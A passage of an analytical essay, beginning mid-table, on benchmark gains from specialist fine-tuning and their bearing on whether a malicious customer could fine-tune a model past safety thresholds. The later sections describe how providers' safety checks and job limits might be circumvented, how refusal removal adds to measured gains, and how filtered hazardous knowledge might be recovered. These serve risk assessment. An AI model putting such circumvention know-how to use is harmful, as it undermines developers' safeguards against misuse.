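| 2025 | CyberPal 2.0 14B | Qwen3 14B | Security average | 69.6 | 81.8 | +12.2 | 40% | – |
| 2026 | RedSage 8B | Qwen3 8B | Security average | 75.7 | 81.1 | +5.4 | 22% | 86.3 (GPT-5) |
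| 2026 | MiST 8B | Qwen3 8B | Security average | 48.6 | 61.7 | +13.1 | 25% | 61.2 (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| 2026 | MiST 32B | Qwen3 32B | Security average | 54.6 | 63.2 | +8.6 | 19% | 61.2 (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-5.5 | CyberGym | 81.8 | 85.6 | +3.8 | 21% | 83.8 (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-5.5 | ExploitGym, old version | 25.95 | 39.5 | +13.55 | 18% | – |
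| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | ExploitGym, new version | 30.3 | 32.1 | +1.8 | 3% | – |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym, new version | 42.4 | 48.5 | +6.1 | 11% | – |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | Web flaws, no source code | 32.0 | 40.3 | +8.3 | 12% | – |

The last row comes from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), which gives OpenAI's results for finding flaws in web applications without seeing their source code.

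Much of the variation in points gained reflects how poorly the base model scored. The base models behind the two largest gains scored zero and near chance, so comparing the column's figures by date is a poor way to identify a trend.

### Have gains over the base shrunk?

A fair test changes only the base model and keeps the training and the exam the same. Teams that train two sizes of model on the same data come close to this. In each such pair in the table, the larger model gained fewer points, though CyberPal's smallest version, at 4B, gained less than the larger ones. Only for MiST did training remove a clearly smaller share of the larger model's errors. The share was about the same at both sizes in the CyberPal and German pairs, and for MedGemma on MedQA it was higher for the larger model.

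Stronger evidence of narrowing comes from the medical training recipe HuatuoGPT-o1, which its makers applied to two base models of similar size. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* includes scores for both on eight exam-style tests and on MR-Bench, where models choose medications and procedures for 1,000 real hospital admissions.

| Test | On Llama 3.1 8B | Errors removed | On Qwen2.5 7B | Errors removed |
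|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 51.8 to 72.3 | 43% | 58.2 to 66.4 | 20% |
| Average of eight exam-style tests | 51.5 to 57.8 | 13% | 54.6 to 58.4 | 8% |
| MR-Bench | 28.5 to 37.3 | 12% | 40.4 to 41.0 | 1% |

Qwen2.5 was the stronger base model on all three measures. It gained less from fine-tuning on each, even as a share of its errors, so having fewer errors to fix can't explain the difference. But the two base models come from different companies and differ in more than strength. On MedQA, the fine-tuned Llama finished six points ahead of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 despite starting from the weaker base, so something about Llama, or about how well the training data suited it, must also have mattered.

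It is harder to tell from successive releases of one specialist model whether the gains have narrowed. Google tested the first MedGemma and MedGemma 2 on different clinical tasks, and OpenAI changed most of its GPT-Rosalind tests between April and June. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same base model, and the gain over that base rose from 20 points to 31. This shows that more training can increase the gain, but not how the gain changes when the base model improves.

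The coding results don't show steadily shrinking gains either. In 2021, Codex made 29% fewer errors than its base model. GPT-5-Codex made 6% fewer than its base on ordinary bug fixes and 26% fewer on large refactoring jobs, and Composer 2.5 made 46% fewer than a base that could already program well. These figures come from different tests, but they show that specializing a model for code can still reduce errors substantially.

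### ExploitGym from June to November

OpenAI's security models are the only series in the table in which each release uses a new base model and the test keeps the same name. Their gain on ExploitGym fell 55%, from 13.55 points in June to 6.1 in November.

Some of that drop would have happened even if the training had worked equally well. GPT-5.5 had 74.05 points left to gain in June, and the training won 18.3% of them. GPT-6 Astra had only 57.6 left. At the same rate, security training would have added:

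0.183 × 57.6 = 10.5 points

About three points of the 7.45-point fall come from Astra's higher starting score. If the test had stayed the same, the other 4.4 would reflect less effective training.

OpenAI changed the test over the summer. If GPT-5.6-Cyber's reported lead held on the new version, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored below 32.1% there. The size of June's gain on the new version depends on GPT-5.5's score, which OpenAI hasn't published. The table shows three possibilities, with GPT-5.5-Cyber at its upper limit in the last two.

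| Effect of the new version on June's scores | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.95 | 39.5 | 13.55 | 18% |
| Lowered both in the same proportion | 21.1 | 32.1 | 11.0 | 14% |
| Lowered only the security version | 25.95 | 32.1 | 6.15 | 8% |

In the last case, the gain in points was the same in June as in November, and the share of errors removed rose from 8% to 11%. This could have happened if GPT-5.5-Cyber had relied on weaknesses in the old test environment and GPT-5.5 had not. There is no direct evidence that it did, but the published scores are consistent with it.

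The new version of the test gives a fairer comparison between August and November. On that version, the gain rose from 1.8 points to 6.1, although the August gain was too small to be reliable. These results don't establish a trend in either direction, because the three releases had different training aims, the test changed between versions, and the number of refusals is unknown.

News reports also disagree about the June baseline. CyberMaterial, a security news site, attributes the 25.95% to the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* attributes it to GPT-5.5, as does OpenAI's announcement. If CyberMaterial were right, the 13.55 points would be the difference between two security models, and there would be no June gain over the base model to compare with November's.

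### Have specialists lost ground to the best general models?

A specialist's gap to the frontier depends on two numbers:

gap to the frontier = gain over the base − (best general model − base model)

In 2024, LlaSMol gained 63.3 points over its base model at predicting reaction products. The base had started only 3.7 points behind the best general model in the comparison, so LlaSMol finished 59.6 points ahead. In 2026, Cursor's training raised Composer 2.5 by 31.3 points, but its base had started 41 points behind Claude Fable 5, so Composer finished 9.7 points behind.

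By this measure, specialist models' leads over general models have mostly shrunk. In coding, Codex led GPT-J by 17 points in 2021, but Composer 2.5 trailed the best general model in 2026. In medicine, Med-PaLM 2 beat GPT-4 by five points on MedQA in May 2023 but had lost the lead by November. In chemistry, the lead on reaction products had fallen to 18 points by August 2026, when ChemDFM-R was compared with Claude Sonnet 5 on different questions. General models stronger than Sonnet 5 already existed, so the true lead may have been smaller.

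General models have also outscored specialist models in other sciences. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on interpreting images from experiments. Four science specialists averaged 25.0%, while 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The best specialist, labelled 397B, scored 29.0%. In astronomy, *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that strong general models gave the most correct answers to open-ended questions in the style of science Olympiads.

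Specialist models have kept a lead in some narrow areas. ReTriP solved 40% of synthesis-planning problems, while a much larger general model solved 2%. In security, Ovadia and colleagues tested Qwen3 235B alongside their own models, with reasoning turned off. Qwen3 235B averaged 58.1 and their MiST 8B averaged 61.7, so security training raised the score more than making the base model nearly 30 times larger did.

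Specialists built from frontier models don't start behind general models. GPT-6 Cyber was built from OpenAI's flagship, so any gain over that base put it ahead of the best model OpenAI sold to other customers. Specialists therefore lose ground to general models mainly when they are built from small or older models.

### Is the next general model worth more?

The table compares how much the specialist and a newer general model each improved on the same base model. The newer model is from the same developer as the base, except in the last two rows, where Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 4B is used in place of a successor to Google's Gemma 3 4B.

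| Test | Specialist's gain | Newer general model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal* cases | +13.0 (Med42-v1-70B) | +31.1 (Llama 3 70B) |
| SEC-bench Pro | +6.7 (GPT-5.5-Cyber) | +16.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ExploitGym, new version | +1.8 (GPT-5.6-Cyber) | +12.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| CursorBench 3.1 | +20.3 (Composer 2) | +15.7 (Kimi K2.6) |
| CursorBench 3.1 | +31.3 (Composer 2.5) | +20.8 (Kimi K2.7 Code) |
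| MedQA | +18.4 (MedGemma 1.5) | +26.1 (Qwen3 VL 4B) |
| Microscope slides | +32.9 (MedGemma 1.5) | +4.7 (Qwen3 VL 4B) |

On medical questions and in security, the newer general model improved more than the fine-tuned model did, typically by about twice as much or more. Genomics analysis also improved far more from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol than it did from GPT-Rosalind-5.5's life sciences training.

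Fine-tuned models came out ahead when their developers had a lot of computing power, as Cursor did, or images that general models had probably seen little of, as Google did. Those conditions matter more than the date. The oldest comparison in the table, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, already favoured the new general model by more than two to one, so new general models were beating specialists before 2026.

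Companies have begun training their general models on data from their specialist coding models, so some of the generation gain in the right-hand column may come from the same kind of specialist training as the gain in the left-hand column.

### What scaling research predicts

Researchers who study scaling fit equations to many training runs to see how results change with model size and data. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took a model with 2.8 billion weights at 15 points during its pretraining and fine-tuned each version on small samples of five kinds of data. The results fit this equation:

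L = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the fine-tuned model predicts new text from the field. Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that no training can remove. G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, is what remains of the bracket after unlimited pretraining. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of data.

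The equation gives the benefit of increasing the fine-tuning data from f₁ to f₂:

benefit = (A·p^−α + G)·(f₁^−β − f₂^−β)

As pretraining continues, the first bracket approaches G. Fine-tuning therefore adds less to a model with more pretraining, but its benefit shrinks towards zero only if G is zero. The next table shows how much the loss falls when the fine-tuning data grows from 100 to 1,000 points, calculated from Barnett's fitted constants.

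| Fine-tuning data | After 1,000 pretraining steps | After 143,000 steps | With unlimited pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Biographies from an invented world | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The benefit nearly disappears for mathematics papers, since a model can learn how mathematicians write during pretraining. More than half of the benefit remains for the invented biographies, whose facts a model can't learn that way.

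Similarity to the pretraining data doesn't fully explain the transfer gaps, though. Barnett's third dataset of ordinary text, a collection of company emails, was in the pretraining data but still had a larger transfer gap than the mathematics papers, which were not. The experiments were small, and Barnett warns against extending the results to frontier models.

*When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) fits a law in which the effects of model size and fine-tuning data multiply, so a given increase in fine-tuning data removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss at every model size. A better base model has less avoidable loss to remove, so the absolute gain is smaller even though the training is proportionally just as effective. Most of the paired model sizes in security and German medicine roughly fit this pattern.

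*Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) shows that results after fine-tuning depend on a model's design as well as its size, which is a reason to distrust comparisons across model families. In experiments with many training datasets, *OpenDataArena* (2025) found that weaker base models could improve greatly but might still finish behind stronger ones, and that a strong enough base model could make better use of the same data.

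The clearest evidence against narrowing comes from a Brazilian study, *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025). The researchers expected specialisation to help larger models less. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5B to 14B, on Portuguese web pages. For each model, they trained one version on general pages and the others only on legal, medical or accounting pages, with the same computing budget for all. They then tested the models on recent Brazilian professional exams and measured how much probability each assigned to the correct answer.

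The specialised models did better than the general ones at every size. As size increased, their lead stayed about the same in law and seemed to grow in medicine and accounting. In law, the largest specialised model reached its best result with 4.3 times less compute than its general counterpart, compared with 1.6 times less for the smallest.

That last finding is less impressive than it sounds. Judging by the ratios, the general models reached their best results after about 54 billion tokens at both sizes. The whole change came from the specialised models peaking earlier, after 33.6 billion tokens at 1.5B parameters and 12.6 billion at 14B. The legal collection held only 8.4 billion tokens, so the specialised 14B model peaked after one and a half passes through it, perhaps because it had begun to memorise the pages. The specialised models' lead is still good evidence that specialisation keeps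 helping as models grow, at least up to 14B and compared with general training of the same length.

### Four explanations for a smaller gain

Saturation is the simplest explanation. If the base model already gets most of a test right, fine-tuning should add fewer points but still remove about the same share of errors, and larger gains should reappear on a harder test. GPT-5.5-Cyber fits this pattern well, since it gained far fewer points on CyberGym than on ExploitGym but removed about a fifth of the errors on both. Test makers respond to saturation by adding new problems. According to noze, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with recent flaws because the original no longer separated the best models. Astra scores far lower on the new problems, so a security model again has room to show a gain. Saturation can't explain the HuatuoGPT-o1 results, where the share of errors removed fell by half or more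 on two of the three measures when the base model was stronger.

General training may also already cover what a specialist model would learn. In that case, gains should be small for widely published material and large for rare or private material, whatever the starting score. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that the benefit of specialised pretraining depends partly on how similar the field's data is to the general pretraining data. This explanation fits more of the cases than any other. MedGemma gained more on microscope slides than on exam questions, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gained on unpublished laboratory protocols but not on well-known ones.

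Fine-tuning also brought a large gain on a niche task in materials science. *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Reliable VASP INCAR Generation* (2026) tested models on writing settings files for a program that simulates materials. The best untuned model scored 48.67, while a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B scored 89.88 with the help of software that corrects rule violations. Most of the gain came from the fine-tuning. Few web pages explain which settings suit which material, so a general model had little chance to learn this.

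Better prompting of the base model would shrink the gains from fine-tuning even if the training stayed the same. If that is the cause, the gains should disappear when both models get equally good prompts or reference material. This happened with many of the older medical models, and most of RedSage's lead disappeared when its raw base model was given five worked examples. In *MedMeta* (2026), MedGemma and Gemma wrote the conclusions of reviews that combine many medical studies. When both models had the source material, neither experts nor language-model judges found a significant difference. When the models relied on memory, the language-model judges rated MedGemma higher. Prompting can't account for gains like LlaSMol's, where the base model still scored zero when given a worked example.

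Finally, there may be a real limit on what fine-tuning can add. If the training data sets that limit, different base models should finish at about the same level, and the strongest should gain least. *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (2025) reports this pattern for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which reached similar scores after the same training on telecoms documents. The two MiST models finished 1.5 points apart, and the two HuatuoGPT-o1 models finished within a point of each other on the eight exam-style tests. The materials models also finished close together, with Qwen3 4B slightly ahead of Qwen3 8B.

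Fine-tuning is also limited in what it can teach. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) describes models trained to choose among options, such as the right category for a bank customer's question. Fine-tuning raised a 0.6B model from 22.2% to 60.5% on that task, partly by teaching it the answer format. A 4B model improved mainly in the areas the training covered, and the training could not add general knowledge that the base model lacked.

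But this limit can change, and a plateau may only mean that a team has run out of good data. MedGemma 27B scored 23 points higher than MedGemma 4B on MedQA, so the larger model learned more from similar text data. Composer 2.5 gained 11 points more than Composer 2 from the same base. After training on 100 billion tokens of code, Codex could solve problems that its base model couldn't solve in 100 attempts.

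### Specialists that nobody released

A company has little reason to release a specialist model that shows no improvement, so the table probably overstates the typical gain. The choice of tests has a similar effect. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) tested UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, on two new tests of medical terms. It did worse than the general model on both, although it scores 18 points higher than its base on the MedQA exam.

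The medical survey with the HuatuoGPT-o1 scores also compares 13 published medical models with their bases. Twelve beat their bases on average across the exam-style tests, and the exception seems to have had faulty weights. Ten beat their bases on MR-Bench, a test that developers didn't choose. MedGemma 4B gained on every exam-style test but scored ten points below its base, Gemma 3, on MR-Bench.

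Selective publication can also hide narrowing. Suppose that fine-tuning once added ten points on average and now adds two, that results vary between projects with a standard deviation of five points, and that teams publish only when the specialist beats its base. With a normal spread of results, the published record would look like this:

| True average gain | Share of projects published | Average published gain |
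|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98% | 10.3 points |
| 2 points | 66% | 4.8 points |

A real fall of eight points would appear as a fall of 5.5, because a third of the later projects would not be visible. The projects that remain visible overstate the average gain more as true gains shrink.

The bias can also go the other way, because academics can build a paper on the failure of other people's specialists, as several studies of older medical models did, and companies can keep their most successful specialists private. Comparisons of two model sizes within one project are less affected by these biases because the same team reports both, but a team can still leave out a size that did badly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 unusually includes tests on which the specialist scored below its base model. If more developers published such results, it would be easier to tell a real decline in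 gains from a change in which specialists are made public.

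## What the cases show about a malicious fine-tuning customer

Specialist models made from frontier models mostly improved on their bases by small amounts. In OpenAI's published comparisons for GPT-5-Codex, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and its security models, more than half of the gains were under four points. A developer that sells fine-tuning might find this reassuring and reason as follows:

1. Expert teams with large budgets added little to strong general models.
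2. A malicious customer has less data, computing and skill than those teams.
3. The customer would therefore add even less, in any subject.
4. A model that passed its safety tests would still be safe after a customer trained it.

Fine-tuning adds little to strong base models on average, but some gains are larger. GPT-5-Codex gained 17.4 points on large refactoring jobs, and GPT-5.5-Cyber gained 13.55 points at writing exploits, though some of the exploit gain may come from fewer refusals. The average also applies only to strong base models, and fine-tuning services mostly offer smaller or older ones.

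Customers can gain a great deal on narrow tasks with such models. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud company, fine-tuning raised the score of Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, from 41.4% to about 97%, which removed roughly 95% of its errors (AWS News, *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*, 2026). AWS also advertises an average accuracy gain of 66% from reinforcement fine-tuning (*Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average*, 2025). If that figure is relative, a model can gain that much only if it starts at about 60% or lower, so the base models probably did badly on many of the tasks.

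### What customers can train in late 2026

OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can't train its recent models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, which date from April 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out 17 months later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs on January 6, 2027, and eight days later it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with customers' versions of them. For reinforcement learning, customers could use only o4-mini, as one complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*.

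Microsoft offers reinforcement learning on o4-mini to any customer and on GPT-5 by invitation. It also let existing customers keep training GPT-4o, according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026).

Google offers newer models for fine-tuning, but from its smaller Flash line. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google's supervised fine-tuning guide also uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example.

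AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model that customers can fine-tune, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. When AWS introduced that option, its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude.

Amazon also hosts training for open models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the smaller gpt-oss model, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists the larger one on a second service, SageMaker.

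| Service | Models that customers can train | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, existing customers only | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Supervised |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini; GPT-5 by invitation | Reinforcement learning |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Supervised, reinforcement learning |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Reinforcement learning |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 models, Amazon's Nova models | Supervised |
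| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | Reinforcement learning |
| Amazon SageMaker | Open models, including gpt-oss-120b | Supervised, preference tuning, reinforcement learning |

The table gives the main options rather than every model. The companies published these lists between March and November 2026 and may have changed some since.

OpenAI describes the most detailed safety check. It screens the training data and tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts. It blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. No category is specifically about biology, chemistry or hacking, although the one for illicit acts may cover some of each. The test measures whether a model will produce harmful answers, so it could miss an increase in ability.

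Google Cloud's overview of model tuning describes no comparable test of the finished model. But Google runs automated classifiers that look for abuse while customers use its models, according to *Abuse monitoring*.

Limits on the size of a training job restrict customers less than they appear to. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement learning job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further limit on cost. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a maximum of 20,000 prompts. Google lets customers train an already tuned model again, so a limit on one job wouldn't cap the total amount of training.

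### Why a customer might gain less than an expert team

The teams behind the largest gains had resources that few customers could match. Cursor probably used more compute to train Composer 2.5 than Moonshot used to train the base model. Google had millions of medical images and could mix them into Gemma's original training data. OpenAI trained the first Codex on 100 billion tokens of code, about 2,000 times as many as a full training file on its fine-tuning service might hold.

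Some of the other restrictions offer less protection than they seem to. For example, Google's reinforcement learning service trains only an adapter, not the whole model, but LlaSMol also used adapters, and its gains in chemistry were among the largest of any specialist model.

Limits on the amount of training data would stop only some projects. The 46,000 examples used to train ether0 to predict reaction products would fit within OpenAI's limit but are more than twice Amazon's. The 10,437 questions Google used to train MedGemma 27B on patient records would fit within both limits.

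A malicious customer also faces obstacles that honest specialist teams don't. The customer has to get past the company's checks, and the most useful training data for a dangerous skill is often the easiest to recognise as dangerous, so an attacker may have to use less direct data. The company can also look at who the customer is, withdraw access and keep the evidence.

An attacker can avoid a closed provider's controls by downloading an open model instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors can fine-tune open models for harmful uses, while providers of closed models have more control and can monitor use. A closed fine-tuning service therefore adds to the danger mainly if customers can use it to train a model that is better than the best open ones. This is unlikely with GPT-4.1 or Claude 3 Haiku, but more plausible with Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.

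Expertise is probably the laboratories' least durable advantage. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are reducing the skill needed to adapt specialised biology models. An argument that relies on customers' inexperience will weaken as these assistants improve.

### Why a customer might gain more

Legitimate developers usually avoid training their models on the most hazardous subjects. OpenAI, for example, didn't specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology. Specialist models also tend to improve most on work that resembles their training, as GPT-5-Codex did on large refactoring jobs. A malicious customer could choose to train a model on a hazardous subject, and a developer who looks only at average gains could miss the improvement in that subject.

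One narrow skill can matter more than a higher average. OpenAI gives a related reason for setting its level of concern for protein binding at 50%. Errors compound across the steps of a project, so one step with a low success rate can hold back all of it.

Suppose that a project has ten steps and that a model succeeds at nine of them 95% of the time but at the tenth only 10% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model gets one attempt at each, its chance of finishing is:

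0.95⁹ × 0.10 = 6%

Fine-tuning then raises the weakest step to 60% and leaves the others alone:

0.95⁹ × 0.60 = 38%

The average score over the ten steps has risen only five points, from 86.5 to 91.5, but the model is six times as likely to finish. Adding five points to every step instead would have raised the average by the same amount and made the chance of finishing 15%.

A security model from Google provides a real example of how a modest overall gain can include new results. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and the standard Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47. That difference could easily be chance, but ten of the security model's findings didn't appear in any other model's results, and an attacker may need only one flaw. The standard model might have found some of the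 ten if Google had run it again.

Google says Flash Cyber is as useful for attack as for defence and gives it only to governments and trusted partners. Ordinary customers can fine-tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, the standard model it was made from. They don't have Google's security data, but Google evidently thinks a specialist version of this model needs tighter control.

Gains can also be larger where a developer has kept dangerous material out of the base model's training. Such a model may score poorly on the excluded subject but well on every related one, so a small amount of the missing material could improve it a lot. The evidence comes from biological models, which learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether excluding data keeps such models safe. Princeton CITP's summary of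 the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the models and that common techniques can recover it. GovAI concludes that excluding data slows attackers but doesn't stop them.

These were open models. A company that runs a closed service has an extra defence, because it can screen customers' files for the material it left out of the base model's training.

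### The most direct test

In an August 2025 study, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss for dangerous abilities, which avoided the problem of generalising from honest specialists. They assumed a budget at least 200 times the cost at which Microsoft pauses a fine-tuning job. The resulting model was still weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, it scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. The two models scored about the same on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

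The researchers attribute most of the gain in biology to the model refusing less and using a web browser. In cybersecurity, where training made little difference, the model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

The result supports the developer's argument for that model at that time, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what fine-tuning could add. Wallace and colleagues write that their training data was fairly small and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might add more. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose developers hadn't reduced the biology data in the same way, so the filtering may have removed too little ability for an attacker to gain much by reversing it.

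Base models have also improved a lot since. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and found that they outscored every human expert on its question-and-answer biology tests. An attacker who could fine-tune a model like that wouldn't need fine-tuning to improve it much.

Since then, studies of biological models have tested whether further training could undo a safeguard, and OpenAI has checked whether security training pushed GPT-5.6-Cyber over the company's Critical threshold. This work doesn't show what a malicious customer could do with a current frontier model through a fine-tuning service.

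### Distance from the threshold

Whether fine-tuning makes a model dangerous depends on how close to dangerous it already is. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60 on some test dangerous, and the gains from fine-tuning projects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points. The table shows the chance that one project raises a model's score to 60 or above, for three base models and three average gains.

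| Base model's score | Points below the threshold | Average gain of 2.5 | Average gain of 5 | Average gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 45 | 15 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 57 | 3 | 46% | 66% | 92% |

For the model that scores 45, doubling the average gain from five points to ten raises the chance of crossing the threshold from 2.3% to 16%. Keeping the average gain at five points but starting with the model that scores 57 raises the chance to 66%. A developer could therefore measure the average gain very accurately and still misjudge the risk.

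The chance that at least one customer crosses the threshold also rises with the number of customers. If ten people independently trained the model that scores 45, with an average gain of five points, the chance that at least one crossed it would be about 21%.

A safety case can also become invalid when the developer offers a new base model. GPT-6 Astra scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which would use up most of a 15-point margin before any customer fine-tuned the new model.

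### A claim that a safety case could defend

The evidence supports a limited claim about one model, one kind of harm and one service:

> With its refusals removed, this model scores at least 20 points below our level of concern on each test for this harm. Training within this service's limits is unlikely to close that gap.

The margin of 20 points is slightly more than the 17.4 that GPT-5-Codex gained on refactoring, the largest gain over a frontier base among the specialists with published scores. It is a judgement, not a law, and it depends on several assumptions:

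- The model's general training covered the subject well. Specialists gained 30 to 60 points on some medical images and chemistry tasks that their base models had probably seen little of, so 20 would be too few for such subjects, or for one that the developer had filtered out.
- The tests measure the skills that limit an attacker, one by one, and the developer has set the level of concern correctly. An average over many skills could hide a large gain in the one that matters.
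- The developer gave the base model good prompts, tools and plenty of computing when testing it. Otherwise part of the margin is only poor testing.
- Customers can't get around the limits by resuming jobs, training the same model repeatedly or opening more accounts.
- The developer has tried to train this model for this harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the gain was well under 20 points.

The same evidence can't support a broader claim that a developer might be tempted to make:

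> Specialist models gain only a few points on average, so no customer could make our model dangerous.

This argument uses an average over legitimate subjects as a maximum for dangerous ones, and it leaves out the base model's score. It would fail for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI already rates High in biology. A developer who offered fine-tuning on such a model could no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, and would have to argue instead that its safeguards work.
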